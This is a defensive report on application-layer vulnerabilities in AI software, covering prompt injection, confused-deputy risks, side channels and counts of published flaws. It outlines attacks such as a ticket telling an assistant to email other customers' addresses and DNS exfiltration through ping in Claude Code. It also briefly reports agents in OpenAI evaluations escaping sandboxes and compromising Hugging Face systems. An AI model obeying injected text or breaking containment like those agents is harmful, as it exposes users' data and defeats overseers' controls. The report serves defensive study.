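# Application-Layer Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Software: Where Security Failures Occur and What Reduces Them

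## What the layers of an AI application are

An AI application is a program that hands part of its work to a machine-learning model and acts on the result. In most current products the model is a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces more text. Other software loads the model, passes it requests, finds the documents it needs and carries out whatever its output calls for, and all of it runs on ordinary computers and networks. An attacker can target any of these parts. Security writers often claim that most failures occur in the software that runs or surrounds the model, and few in the network or hardware underneath. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a failure and on where "the application" begins, and people in the field draw that boundary in quite different places.

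For most purposes, an AI application can be divided into three layers. The infrastructure layer consists of hardware, drivers, operating systems, containers (packages that isolate one program from others), cloud accounts and networks. The model-serving layer is the software that loads a model, accepts requests and returns outputs. Common examples are vLLM, Triton, TorchServe and Ollama. The application layer is the code around the model, including the user interface, prompts, document search, tools, permissions and the handling of outputs.

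### One request to a support assistant

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that reads support tickets, searches company documents, queries an order database and sends email. A customer writes that a kettle has not arrived and asks whether a refund is still possible. The request takes roughly this route:

1. The customer's browser opens an encrypted connection to the shop's cloud account, where a load balancer passes the request to one of several machines. This is the infrastructure layer. An attacker here can try to intercept the traffic or flood the connection, and for that it makes no difference what the ticket says.
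2. A web front end checks the login cookie, works out which customer is writing and stores the ticket. The application layer begins here.
3. The application's code starts to assemble a prompt, the text that the model will process. It joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) to the customer's words, so that both end up in one stream of text. This is still the application layer.
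4. The code searches the company's documents. It converts the ticket into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, compares that list with stored lists for each passage, and copies the closest passages, say the refund policy, into the prompt. Engineers call this retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and it too belongs to the application layer.
5. The finished prompt goes to the model server, which holds the model in memory, schedules the request alongside others and returns an output. This is the model-serving layer, although the graphics processors that do the arithmetic are infrastructure.
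6. The output is not an answer yet. It is a structured request to look up the order. The model has no connection to the database, so application code has to read the request, check that this customer owns the order, run the query, and send the result back to the model server with the rest of the prompt.
7. The next output is the reply. The application formats it, shows it in the browser and emails a copy. If the code inserts the output into the web page unchecked, a harmful script in it can run in the customer's browser.

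Five of the seven steps fall in the application layer, but that number depends on how finely the list divides the work and doesn't show where attackers succeed.

The tool call in step 6 increases the potential harm the most. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a model that only emits text can mislead or offend, while an application that gives the model access to files, email or databases can turn a bad output into an external effect. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a study of the Model Context Protocol (a standard way of connecting models to tools), describes the host application as the last programmable control point before a tool runs. If the shop's code skips the ownership check, no later step makes up for the omission.

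A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The ticket crosses such a boundary when it enters the prompt, and the model's output crosses another when it becomes a database query. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists the trusted inputs for each part of a system: the system prompt for the model, the values returned by function calls for the tool layer, and retrieval results for the memory layer. An attacker who controls one of these inputs can use it to attack the system.

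### Where the model server belongs

The published schemes differ most on step 5. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a study of flaws in LLM software, divide the field into data, model and application layers. They put Triton and Ollama in the model layer, with the libraries that developers use to train and adapt models. They put vector databases, which store the lists of numbers from step 4, in the data layer. Their application layer holds orchestration frameworks such as LangChain (code that chains model calls and tools together), retrieval tools and user interfaces. They list LocalAI as one of these interfaces, but it also runs models, so even within this one scheme the servers fall into two layers.

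Google's *SAIF risk map components*, part of its Secure AI Framework, puts model serving under infrastructure, along with storage and framework code. It puts input and output filters under the model, whereas in the support assistant those filters are application code that the shop's developers write. Google also notes that many companies use remote models through a provider's interface. For those companies, the provider runs and patches the serving layer.

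*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) instead includes serving, inference, the vector store and retrieval among the twelve stages of its application layer. It treats serving and inference as separate stages because attackers target serving by tampering with configurations or exhausting resources, and target inference through prompts.

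The scope of "infrastructure" also varies between papers. *InferD* (2026) uses "AI inference infrastructure" for model servers, while *Here is a GIFT* (2026) groups Triton with programming libraries such as PyTorch as "AI infrastructure systems". In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) include any reusable layer for building and operating AI systems, such as retrieval, agent orchestration and user interfaces. Of the 688 code repositories they collected, 373 are for agent orchestration and 149 for serving and inference. They exclude finished end-user applications, but they count a flaw in an agent framework as an infrastructure flaw, which would be an application flaw under Wang's definition.

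Wang and colleagues would therefore assign a flaw in Ollama to the model layer, while Google would assign the same flaw to infrastructure and Batzolis and colleagues would assign it to the application. These choices can greatly change each layer's share of the flaws. Wang and colleagues assign 50.3 percent of the flaws they studied to the application layer and 42.7 percent to the model layer, so merging the two would produce a single layer with 93 percent of the same flaws.

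Serving can reasonably be treated as its own layer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* proposes that two layers are separate if an attack across one boundary goes unseen at the other without extra instrumentation, and if the controls that work at one do not apply at the other. Model servers seem to meet at least the second condition. Patching the server does not stop a malicious ticket, and tightening permissions on order lookups does not prevent the server from running code hidden in a model file. Failures also spread differently because one server may handle many users and applications at once, as *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) argues. That paper also warns against security evaluations that stop at model behaviour or "application-layer prompt attacks". The rest of this report treats serving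 separately from the application wherever the data allow.

"Application layer" also has an older meaning in networking. It is the seventh of seven layers in the OSI model, a standard description of how computers communicate. *Addressing Challenges in Application Security* (Graf, 2005), a white paper from the security vendor Watchfire, gives the web protocol HTTP as an example. A flood of web requests is an application-layer attack in that sense, but this report treats it as a network-level threat because it works regardless of what the shop's code does with a ticket. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (2026) places prompt attacks in an additional "semantic layer" because they travel inside valid web requests and work through the meaning of the words.

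### A short vocabulary of flaws

A reported flaw in published software usually gets a CVE ID, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* defines as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability. According to TechTarget's *What is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)?*, the flaw must be fixable independently of other flaws and affect a single codebase, and a vendor must acknowledge its effect on security. The system suits software that many people install. A mistake in the shop's private prompt-assembly code will probably never get a CVE ID, because nobody else runs that code.

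A CWE number identifies a kind of weakness, so many CVEs can share one CWE. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the CWE list, covers prompt injection in *CWE-1427*. Vulnerabilities also receive severity scores, commonly under CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. PentesterLab's *CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures)* explains that the US National Vulnerability Database adds these scores to CVE records. A high score means that an attack would be easy, damaging or both, whether or not anyone has carried one out.

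Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the developer's intent. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* attributes the weakness to how the product builds its prompts, which causes the model to confuse user-supplied input with the developer's directives. For example, a customer might write a ticket that reads like an instruction to reveal another person's order. The injection is indirect if the instruction is in something the assistant retrieves, such as a document or a forwarded email. Prompt injection matters more when the model is an agent, meaning that it chooses and carries out actions through tools, as the support assistant does.

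The other flaws, such as path traversal, are older than language models. If the assistant saves attachments in one folder under the file names customers choose, a name that includes steps up the folder tree can make the code write elsewhere on the machine.

Unsafe deserialization can occur when a program rebuilds a complex object from a saved file. Some file formats, including one long common for model weights, let a file carry commands that run during the rebuilding. Dong and colleagues describe a case in LLaMA-Factory, a tool for adapting models to new tasks. A user supplies the path to an adapter (a small file of extra weights), and the code passes the file at that path to a loading function called `torch.load`. If the path leads to a malicious file on a remote site, the attacker's commands run on the machine running LLaMA-Factory. Analysts call the user's path the source and the loading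 function the sink, the operation that does harm if it receives attacker-controlled data.

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker supplies an address and the server fetches it. For example, a ticket might contain a link that appears to lead to a photo of a broken kettle but leads to an administration page inside the shop's network, which the server can reach but the attacker cannot. Among 232 AI-infrastructure flaws with published details, Dong and colleagues found 11 SSRF flaws across seven projects and nine model-loading deserialization flaws across five.

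Attackers can exploit flaws such as path traversal, unsafe deserialization and SSRF without involving the model, so these are LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities. Prompt injection works only through the model, which makes it an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability.

### Vulnerability, exposure and incident

A vulnerability is a flaw in software. An exposure is a flawed or unprotected system that attackers can reach, and an incident is an event in which harm or unauthorised access occurred. (The "E" in CVE also stands for exposures, but TechTarget's entry describes the catalogue as simply a list of vulnerabilities, whatever its name.)

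Ollama illustrates the difference between a flaw and an exposure. Researchers found a path-traversal flaw in it, nicknamed Probllama. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but operators who follow its documentation for multi-user setups open it to every network interface. *InferD* attributes Probllama's remote exploitability to that setting. Outsiders could use the flaw to take full control of a machine opened this way, but could not exploit it on a machine that kept the default.

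An exposure does not require a coding error. Ray, a framework for running AI workloads across many machines, has a dashboard with no login by design, because its developers assume it is behind a firewall. Where operators left the firewall out, attackers used Ray's interface to break in on a large scale, in a campaign that researchers named ShadowRay. These events would appear differently in counts of CVEs, open servers found by internet scans, and break-ins.

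*How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, states of orchestration and "glue code" that "Most real-world failures originate here", and not in the model itself. This may well be right, but the guide gives no data and does not define a failure, so it is unclear whether the claim is about flaws, open servers or break-ins.

### The 75 percent figure

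Similar claims are at least 25 years old. *Web Apps Pose Security Threat* (Fisher, 2001) quoted Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, as saying, without giving a number, that most successful attacks already targeted applications because the important data was there.

The most widely repeated figure was 75 percent, usually attributed to Theresa Lanowitz, then a research director at the analyst firm Gartner. Lanowitz told a Gartner conference in Phoenix in September 2004 that "75 percent of hacks happen at the application." eWeek and Channel Insider's *App Developers Need to Redouble Security Efforts* (2004) carried the same report of the talk. The report doesn't give a sample, a time period or a definition of a hack.

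The figure predates Lanowitz. In Information Age's *Application defence*, from around the beginning of 2002, another Gartner analyst, John Pescatore, put about 75 percent of "web attacks" at the application layer. This is a much narrower claim because it covers only attacks on websites, most of which one would expect to involve web applications. By July of that year, Blase (2002), in *Mitigating Web Application Risks With A Security Code Review And Appscan*, credited Gartner with an estimate for "Web site hacks", but the footnote cites another author, not a Gartner document. ISRAEL21c's *Sanctum, Inc. cited as leader in key web security sector*, from about the same time, gives the figure as 75 percent of "hack attacks".

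Sanctum sold a firewall and a scanner for web applications. The company or its products appear in all four articles from 2001 and 2002. This helps explain why people kept repeating the number, though it does not make the number false.

Later sources repeated the 75 percent estimate for application-layer attacks, or gave similar figures, with less and less care about what it was a percentage of. Cribb's *Addressing security misconceptions* (2005) gives "over 70%" of cyber attacks. Briggs's *Application security comes under attack* (2006) gives close to 90 percent of software attacks and credits Gartner and Symantec, but it also quotes a Forrester analyst's view that security estimates such as the annual FBI survey were mostly guesses. Government Technology's *Web Applications*, which also quotes the head of a company selling web scanners, presents the estimate as something a Gartner study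 "determined". *A Holistic Approach to Securing Web Applications* (2010) attributes the 75 percent to unnamed research and applies it to all attacks. F5's *Cure Your Big App Attack* adds that over 90 percent of vulnerabilities are also at the application layer. Security Boulevard's *Mitigating Threats to the Application Layer* (2021) gives more than 80 percent of attacks, and GovLoop gives 80 percent of all cyberattacks, "according to Gartner".

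Some later bibliographies cite a Gartner note from the mid-2000s on application-level security. Gartner may have had data behind the 75 percent figure, but none of the accounts above reproduces any, so readers can't use them to check the figure or tell what it would mean for software built on AI models.

Three later figures for web attacks are all far below 75 percent, and they vary with what is counted. The security consultancy Secodis, which complained that presentations still used old Gartner quotes, compared several reports from 2017. McAfee put web attacks at 4 percent of network attacks. In Verizon's breach report, attacks on web applications made up 15.4 percent of incidents but 29.5 percent of confirmed breaches, where they were the most common cause.

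Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025, and 29 percent reported an attack on their "enterprise GenAI application infrastructure" in the previous twelve months. That wording could cover the shop's prompt code, its model server or the cloud account under both, so the survey doesn't show which layer was attacked.

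## Why attacks on the application pass network defences

None of these figures settles where AI applications fail. The case for blaming the application also rests on an argument from design, which needs no count of attacks:

1. An application has to accept input from strangers.
2. An attack can be a valid request inside an encrypted connection, so network defences let it through.
3. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream and cannot reliably tell them apart.
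4. The application lends the model its own authority, so whoever steers the model can use that authority.
5. Many teams write AI applications and few operate large clouds, so the applications have more authors, and less practised ones.

If the first four claims hold, an attacker with no foothold in the network can do harm through the application. This does not show that most failures occur in the application, because the argument includes no failure rate for any layer.

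### A valid request from a stranger

The shop has to accept tickets from people it does not know. It can require a login, but any customer can get one. The assistant also takes in text from people who never log in, such as suppliers whose documents it searches. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists phishing emails and web search results as routes for prompt injection. The argument is weaker for an assistant that only shop staff use and that searches only the shop's own manuals, because it would take in far less text from strangers.

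A network firewall filters traffic mainly by address, port and connection. The malicious ticket comes from an ordinary address, on the port that every customer uses, so the firewall has to let it in.

Encryption hides the ticket from devices between the customer and the shop, but the shop holds the key, and its load balancer can decrypt the request on arrival. A web application firewall behind the load balancer can then inspect every word, but it may still miss the attack. Cisco's *Comparing AI Application Security to Traditional Cybersecurity* describes such firewalls as filters that block attacks like SQL injection according to a set of policies. Those attacks tend to contain recognisable syntax, whereas a malicious ticket can consist entirely of polite English sentences. Cisco recommends and sells a separate class of filter for model inputs and outputs.

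*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who gets a chatbot to reveal another user's data. On the network, this is "just another API call with a 200 response code", the code for a successful web request. The main difficulty for network defences is therefore interpreting what the request means, and decrypting it does not solve this.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

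Programmers have largely solved a similar problem with databases. Suppose the shop's website has a box for an order number, and the code pastes whatever the customer types into a command in SQL, the usual language for querying databases. The database's parser, which works out the structure of the command, receives a single string. If the customer types SQL syntax instead of a number, the parser treats it as part of the command, and the database may return every order.

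A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the value separately. The code first sends a command with a placeholder:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = ?`

The database parses this and fixes its structure before putting the customer's text in place of the question mark. Whatever the customer typed, the database can only compare it with order numbers, so the defence works even if nobody recognises the attack.

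In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) group SQL injection with other attacks in which data ends up acting as commands. In a buffer overflow, data spills into the part of memory that controls a program, and engineers responded with bounds checks and non-executable memory. In cross-site scripting, a visitor's text runs as code on a web page, and developers contained it by encoding output and restricting where scripts may come from. Narisetty and colleagues sum up this history as "detection lost and structure won". Their table of these attacks lists the fix for prompt injection as "open".

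David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that security staff who know SQL injection tend to expect a similar fix for prompt injection. Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, so it has no such difference to enforce. Training a model to favour the developer's instructions, or marking a passage as data, is an attempt to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

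Chat systems label text with roles such as user or tool to indicate where it came from, but nothing forces the model to follow those labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built probes that measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. Text that imitated a trusted role occupied the same region of the model's representations as text that had that role. The degree of confusion, measured before the model produced any tokens, predicted whether an attack would succeed. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* likewise treats delimiters and role labels as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

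Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved a limit on what better training could achieve. Each token enters a model as a vector (a list of numbers), and the word "refund" gets the same vector whether the developer or the customer wrote it. Imagine an ideal observer who examines one representation and guesses whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

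error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two distributions of representations differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.9 the observer is wrong 5 percent of the time. The error reaches zero only if the distributions do not overlap at all.

Pant and colleagues use this and two further steps to derive that no mechanism working solely inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention. Overlap is certain for the raw word vectors, but the proof assumes it for representations deeper in the model, which context has altered. The result also rules out only the guarantee that re-encoding the same content will never change what the model refuses or authorises. The theorem gives no rate, so a model might break this guarantee very rarely. A plainly worded malicious instruction need not break it at all, because it changes the content.

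The proof also does not apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, structurally block untrusted text from influencing the parts of the model that make control decisions, or have a program outside the model authorise tool calls. Only the last of these options is available to the shop today.

Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not prevent every attack. People often want an agent to follow instructions it finds, such as the documentation for a tool, whereas nobody wants an order number to act as a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes this point and adds that hostile data can do harm even if it contains no instructions. A false refund policy in the shop's document store could lead the assistant to approve the wrong refunds while following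 only the developer's instructions.

Defences against SQL injection came slowly, according to David C's history of the attack. People first described it in the 1990s, and it peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites and few sites had protected themselves. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, even though a complete fix existed.

### The confused deputy

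An injected instruction can do harm because of what the application allows the model to do. This problem is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operating system allowed it to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

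In Hardy's analysis, the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Programmers first added a system call that let the compiler switch between the two, but some applications needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but had none for the billing file and so could not begin the attack.

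The support assistant can be a deputy of this kind. When a customer chats with it, the shop's code can restrict order lookups to that customer's orders, so a malicious ticket gives its author little that they couldn't get by logging in. The risk is greater when the person using the assistant has more authority than the person who wrote the text. Suppose a support manager asks for a summary of the day's tickets. The assistant then has the manager's access to every order while it processes text from a hundred strangers. If one ticket contains an instruction to look up other customers' addresses and email them somewhere, the ownership check passes because the manager is allowed to see those customers' orders.

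Hardy's programmers could attach the right authority to each operation because they knew which line of the compiler wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output. Developers cannot do this with a model's decisions, which don't correspond to identifiable lines of code. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends designing for the consequences. David C takes one rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model handling someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Under this rule, the assistant could summarise strangers' tickets for the manager but could not look up orders or send email while doing so. The shop would lose some convenience because the summary could not include which orders were late.

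Narisetty and colleagues take much the same position, calling injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem". This is probably the strongest premise for the design argument, because it holds whatever causes the model's mistake. It is also the one developers can do the most about.

### How many teams, and how practised

The claim about many application teams and few cloud operators has the least support. Meghnagi and colleagues, who work for Deloitte in Italy, cite a Deloitte report in which 74 percent of organisations expected to use AI agents at least moderately by 2027, but only 21 percent claimed to have a mature model for governing them. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports a similar view from Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the application security guidance project OWASP, who said that most organisations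 deploy agents faster than they can govern them.

The premise is plausible but gives only weak support for a comparison of layers, because neither source counts teams or compares their error rates with those of cloud operators. More teams should mean more separate mistakes, but a single mistake by a large cloud provider can affect many customers. Small teams also make infrastructure mistakes when they run their own servers, as happened when operators left Ray dashboards without a firewall.

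### Detection and repair

The differences between the threats affect daily security work. The table lists SQL injection and prompt injection separately because they have little in common once an attack is under way.

| | Network-level threat, such as a flood | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Any reachable address, or a link along the route | A form field or web parameter that ends up in a query | Any text that ends up in the prompt, including documents and email |
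| What a firewall can inspect | Addresses, ports, traffic volume | Database syntax, once something has decrypted the request | Ordinary sentences, once something has decrypted the request |
| What detection needs | Traffic measurements | Web request logs and database errors | Prompts, outputs, document searches, tool calls and the identity behind each |
| How a fix is made | Filter traffic upstream, add capacity or close a port | Rewrite the query with parameters | Cut permissions, or change the prompt, filters or model, then retest |

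The logging in the last column comes from Meghnagi and colleagues, who also note that prompts routinely contain personal data, so the logs themselves become a sensitive archive. Investigators still need them, because a malicious prompt may succeed in one session and fail in the next, and running it again may prove nothing. David C adds that attackers usually have to refine an injection, so a series of failed tool calls can be an early warning.

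Repairs are also less certain. A parameterised query permanently fixes the vulnerability in that query, but a new system prompt or model version may block one attack route and change the assistant's behaviour somewhere unrelated. Meghnagi and colleagues therefore want a standing set of attack and function tests rerun after every change.

### A cost attack in numbers

Some attacks on an application aim only at its bill. Suppose the shop pays a model provider $3 per million input tokens, an illustrative price, and lets customers attach long documents. An attacker submits 60 requests a minute, each of 100,000 tokens:

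- 60 × 100,000 = 6 million tokens a minute
- 6 × $3 = $18 a minute
- $18 × 1,440 minutes = $25,920 a day

At about four bytes per token, each 100,000-token request is 400,000 bytes. One request a second uses roughly 3 Mbit/s, less than many video streams, so it would not trigger a defence that detects floods by traffic volume. A limit on requests per address might catch a single careless attacker, but an attacker who spreads the requests over 60 accounts sends only one a minute from each.

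The attacker can also get the application to supply the tokens. If a ticket of 1,000 bytes leads the assistant to pull 100,000 tokens of documents into its prompt, the bill stays the same and the attacker's traffic falls to about 8 kbit/s. The six agencies' guidance on agents uses the term "sponge attacks" for inputs designed to use up computing power, memory or calls to outside services. If the shop ran its own model server, the same requests would tie up its graphics processors and slow the service for everyone else.

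The shop can remedy this application-level attack in its own code. Capping the whole prompt, including retrieved documents, at 2,000 tokens would cut the daily cost of the same 60 requests a minute to about $518. A spending limit per account would cut it further. Both measures would inconvenience the occasional customer with a long, legitimate complaint.

### What network controls can still contain

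Network controls can do a good deal to prevent data theft, because an attacker who gets in also needs a way to send the data out. Willison calls it the "lethal trifecta" when a system has access to private data, handles untrusted content and can communicate externally. Blocking outgoing traffic removes the third condition, even if an attacker has tricked the model into trying to send data out.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes a feature built on this idea. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only cached copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network and none can carry a user's data to an attacker. Willison (2026), who welcomed the feature, quotes OpenAI's caveat that injections can still appear in cached pages and uploaded files and affect the accuracy of a reply. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT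 to block data theft*, OpenAI also warns that some risk of theft may remain through connected apps or newly discovered techniques. The article also reports that users give up much of ChatGPT's ability to act as an agent.

Segmentation, the division of a network into zones with restricted traffic between them, limits how far an intruder can go. One of the agencies' invented scenarios closely resembles the shop. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component in an agent that sorts support tickets. Because the agent relies on permission decisions it stored earlier, the attacker can call sensitive account functions. The billing and refund agents share a poorly segmented environment with it, so the attacker reaches them too. Separate zones could have kept the attacker away from the refunds, but would not have prevented the first compromise. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic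 AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC repeated the general advice in August, calling for sandboxing (running a program in a restricted space), human oversight and tight access controls.

These controls fail when they leave an indirect route open. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes one such case in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it exempted `ping`, which checks whether another machine responds. Before `ping` contacts a machine, it looks up the machine's name, and an injected instruction could make the agent put stolen data in that name. The lookup then sent the data to the attacker's name server.

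In the other case, no outside attacker was involved. OpenAI had confined agents to separate sandboxes during internal evaluations, but the agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate with each other and make arbitrary internet requests, and went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The paper attributes this to incomplete enforcement and rejects the conclusion that containment cannot work. That seems fair, though a large shared service is hard to enclose completely.

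The shop's network has to let the support assistant send email because that is part of its job, so a message carrying stolen addresses can leave the same way as an ordinary reply. Restricting recipients to the author of the ticket would stop most of these leaks, but enforcing that rule requires knowing which ticket the assistant is working on, so it belongs in the application. Fogel similarly warns that lists of approved commands made some attacks easier, because the lists already included every command the attacker needed.

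### Threats that stay on the network

No change to prompts or permissions will protect the assistant from a flood of junk traffic.

*Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), showed that an eavesdropper can often infer the topic of a conversation with an AI service without decrypting it. Many AI services stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS, the usual encryption for web traffic, hides the text but adds only a small constant to its length. An internet provider, or whoever runs the Wi-Fi in a café, can therefore record the size of each packet and the time between packets.

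McDonald and Bar Or asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, using 100 phrasings and repeating each one 100 times per model. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers on the sizes and timings of the encrypted replies, holding back 20 phrasings for testing. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 percent means perfect separation of the target topic from the rest. They report scores above 98 percent for 17 models, but their results table supports that count only for a threshold of 97 percent. The classifiers scored lower on Google's and Amazon's models, between 71 and 84 percent.

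Real surveillance would involve far rarer targets, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to traffic with one target conversation for every 10,000 others. For 17 models, the projected attacker would catch 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms. They advise reading this conservatively, and the sample size supports their caution. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had produced a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 3,900, at 95 percent confidence, which would mean two or three false alarms per target. However, more training data improved the attack, and a real observer could watch the same person over many conversations.

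The defences McDonald and Bar Or tried helped only in part. Adding text of random length to each message lowered the attack's score for one model from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Sending tokens in groups of five worked well for most models but barely helped with GPT-4o mini, and they could not explain why. Injecting fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed fixes between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or collected their results, while some other providers declined or never replied.

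*NetEcho* (2025) reconstructs both sides of a conversation from encrypted traffic, not just its topic. The study covered seven deployment scenarios, with an average success rate of 95 percent, and found existing defences ineffective. In both attacks the eavesdropper sends nothing to the application and exploits no flaw in its code. The application's developers can still reduce the leak, for example by having the shop send each reply in one piece. An observer would still learn the reply's total length and the delay before it arrived, and customers would wait longer for the first word.

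## What vulnerability databases show

Several research groups have counted published flaws in AI software, which are easier to count than attacks, but they disagree about which layer has the most. They all use roughly the same method. They choose a set of software, collect the vulnerability reports about it, and label each report by the kind of flaw or the part of the system affected. Their results differ mostly because they chose different software.

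### A majority of one flaw

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest support for blaming the application. Their paper, *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, is the current version of the study first titled *SoK*. They searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for terms such as "LLM", "agent" and "RAG", and kept projects with more than 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity), an update within the past year and more than 30 reported issues. They then removed tutorials, books and similar material by hand, leaving 567 projects.

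They then gathered 4,157 reports from the CVE list, GitHub's advisory database, four security companies and huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. They dropped duplicates, reports about unrelated software and anything from before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which left 597 reports. Two researchers labelled these independently and a third settled disagreements. In a trial batch, the two reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa rose to 0.91 after they clarified their guidelines, and it stayed above 0.8 for the full set. They ended with 529 flaws in 77 projects.

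Wang and colleagues assign 266 of these flaws (50.3 percent) to the application layer, 226 (42.7 percent) to the model layer and 38 (7.2 percent) to the data layer. These counts add up to 530, one too many, because the components listed under the application layer sum to 265. With that correction, the application layer has one more flaw than the other two layers combined. The first version of the study, which covered 75 projects, put the data layer at 7.0 percent.

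The average application-layer project is also about as flawed as the average model-layer project. The 37 application-layer projects average 7.2 flaws each, and the 31 model-layer projects average 7.3. The application layer has more flaws in total because the sample contains six more of its projects. Wang and colleagues attribute the many flaws in user interfaces to their exposure to user input, which is plausible, since interface projects average 10 flaws each. But logging and operations tools average 11.3, and agent frameworks, which also handle a good deal of untrusted text, average only 3.4.

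### Recounting the same flaws

The usual claim is about the software that runs or surrounds the model, which is a broader category than Wang's application layer. It clearly includes model servers, but Wang and colleagues list 21 flaws in serving software and 7 in inference software under the model layer.

The harder decision concerns the 124 flaws in logging and operations tools, which are also under the model layer. Developers use these tools to record prompts, monitor a model's performance and compare versions. One of them is Lunary, where a user from one organisation could create, edit or delete prompts belonging to another. That is an ordinary permissions mistake in a web application whose users happen to be developers. If the shop had a dashboard where staff reviewed the support assistant's prompts, the dashboard would be part of the code around the model. It seems reasonable to count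 these tools too:

266 (application) + 124 (logging and operations) + 28 (serving and inference) = 418

418 ÷ 529 = 79 percent

Using 265 for the application layer gives 417, which is still 79 percent. The next table adds one group at a time, and its last row counts document search as part of the application, as it is in the support assistant.

| What the count includes | Flaws | Share of 529 |
|---|---|---|
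| Wang's application layer | 266 | 50.3% |
| Plus serving and inference | 294 | 55.6% |
| Plus logging and operations tools | 418 | 79.0% |
| Plus retrieval frameworks and vector databases | 447 | 84.5% |

Almost all the remaining vulnerabilities are in frameworks for training models. Whether the majority is modest or large therefore depends on how the logging tools are classified, which is unrelated to how attackers behave.

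A more serious limit on all four shares is the choice of sample. Wang and colleagues selected projects that directly support building or running language models, which leaves out graphics drivers, operating systems, cloud platforms and network equipment. The infrastructure layer therefore could not have had the largest share. The 79 percent describes how flaws are distributed within AI software, and it cannot show that AI software fails more often than the machines and networks underneath it.

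### Mostly old mistakes

Wang and colleagues classify 431 of the 529 flaws (81.5 percent) as traditional, meaning the same mistake could occur in software without a language model. Path traversal accounts for 121, various kinds of injection for 91 and faulty access control for 76.

Wang and colleagues call the other 98 LLM-specific, but most of these are also familiar mistakes. Fifty-four involve careless handling of model files, prompt templates, datasets and similar resources, and 28 of those involve unsafe deserialization while loading a model. Another 16 affect the workflows of operations platforms. They acknowledge that these have traditional causes, but count them as LLM-specific because of what an attacker could damage.

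A newer set of reports shows a similar pattern. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for names and terms connected with language models. They found 295 advisories affecting 133 packages, then checked what each package was for. Of these packages, 84 existed mainly to run or coordinate language models, 16 were supporting software such as vector databases, and 33 had little to do with language models. The last group accounted for 35 advisories, so about one in eight keyword matches was a false positive.

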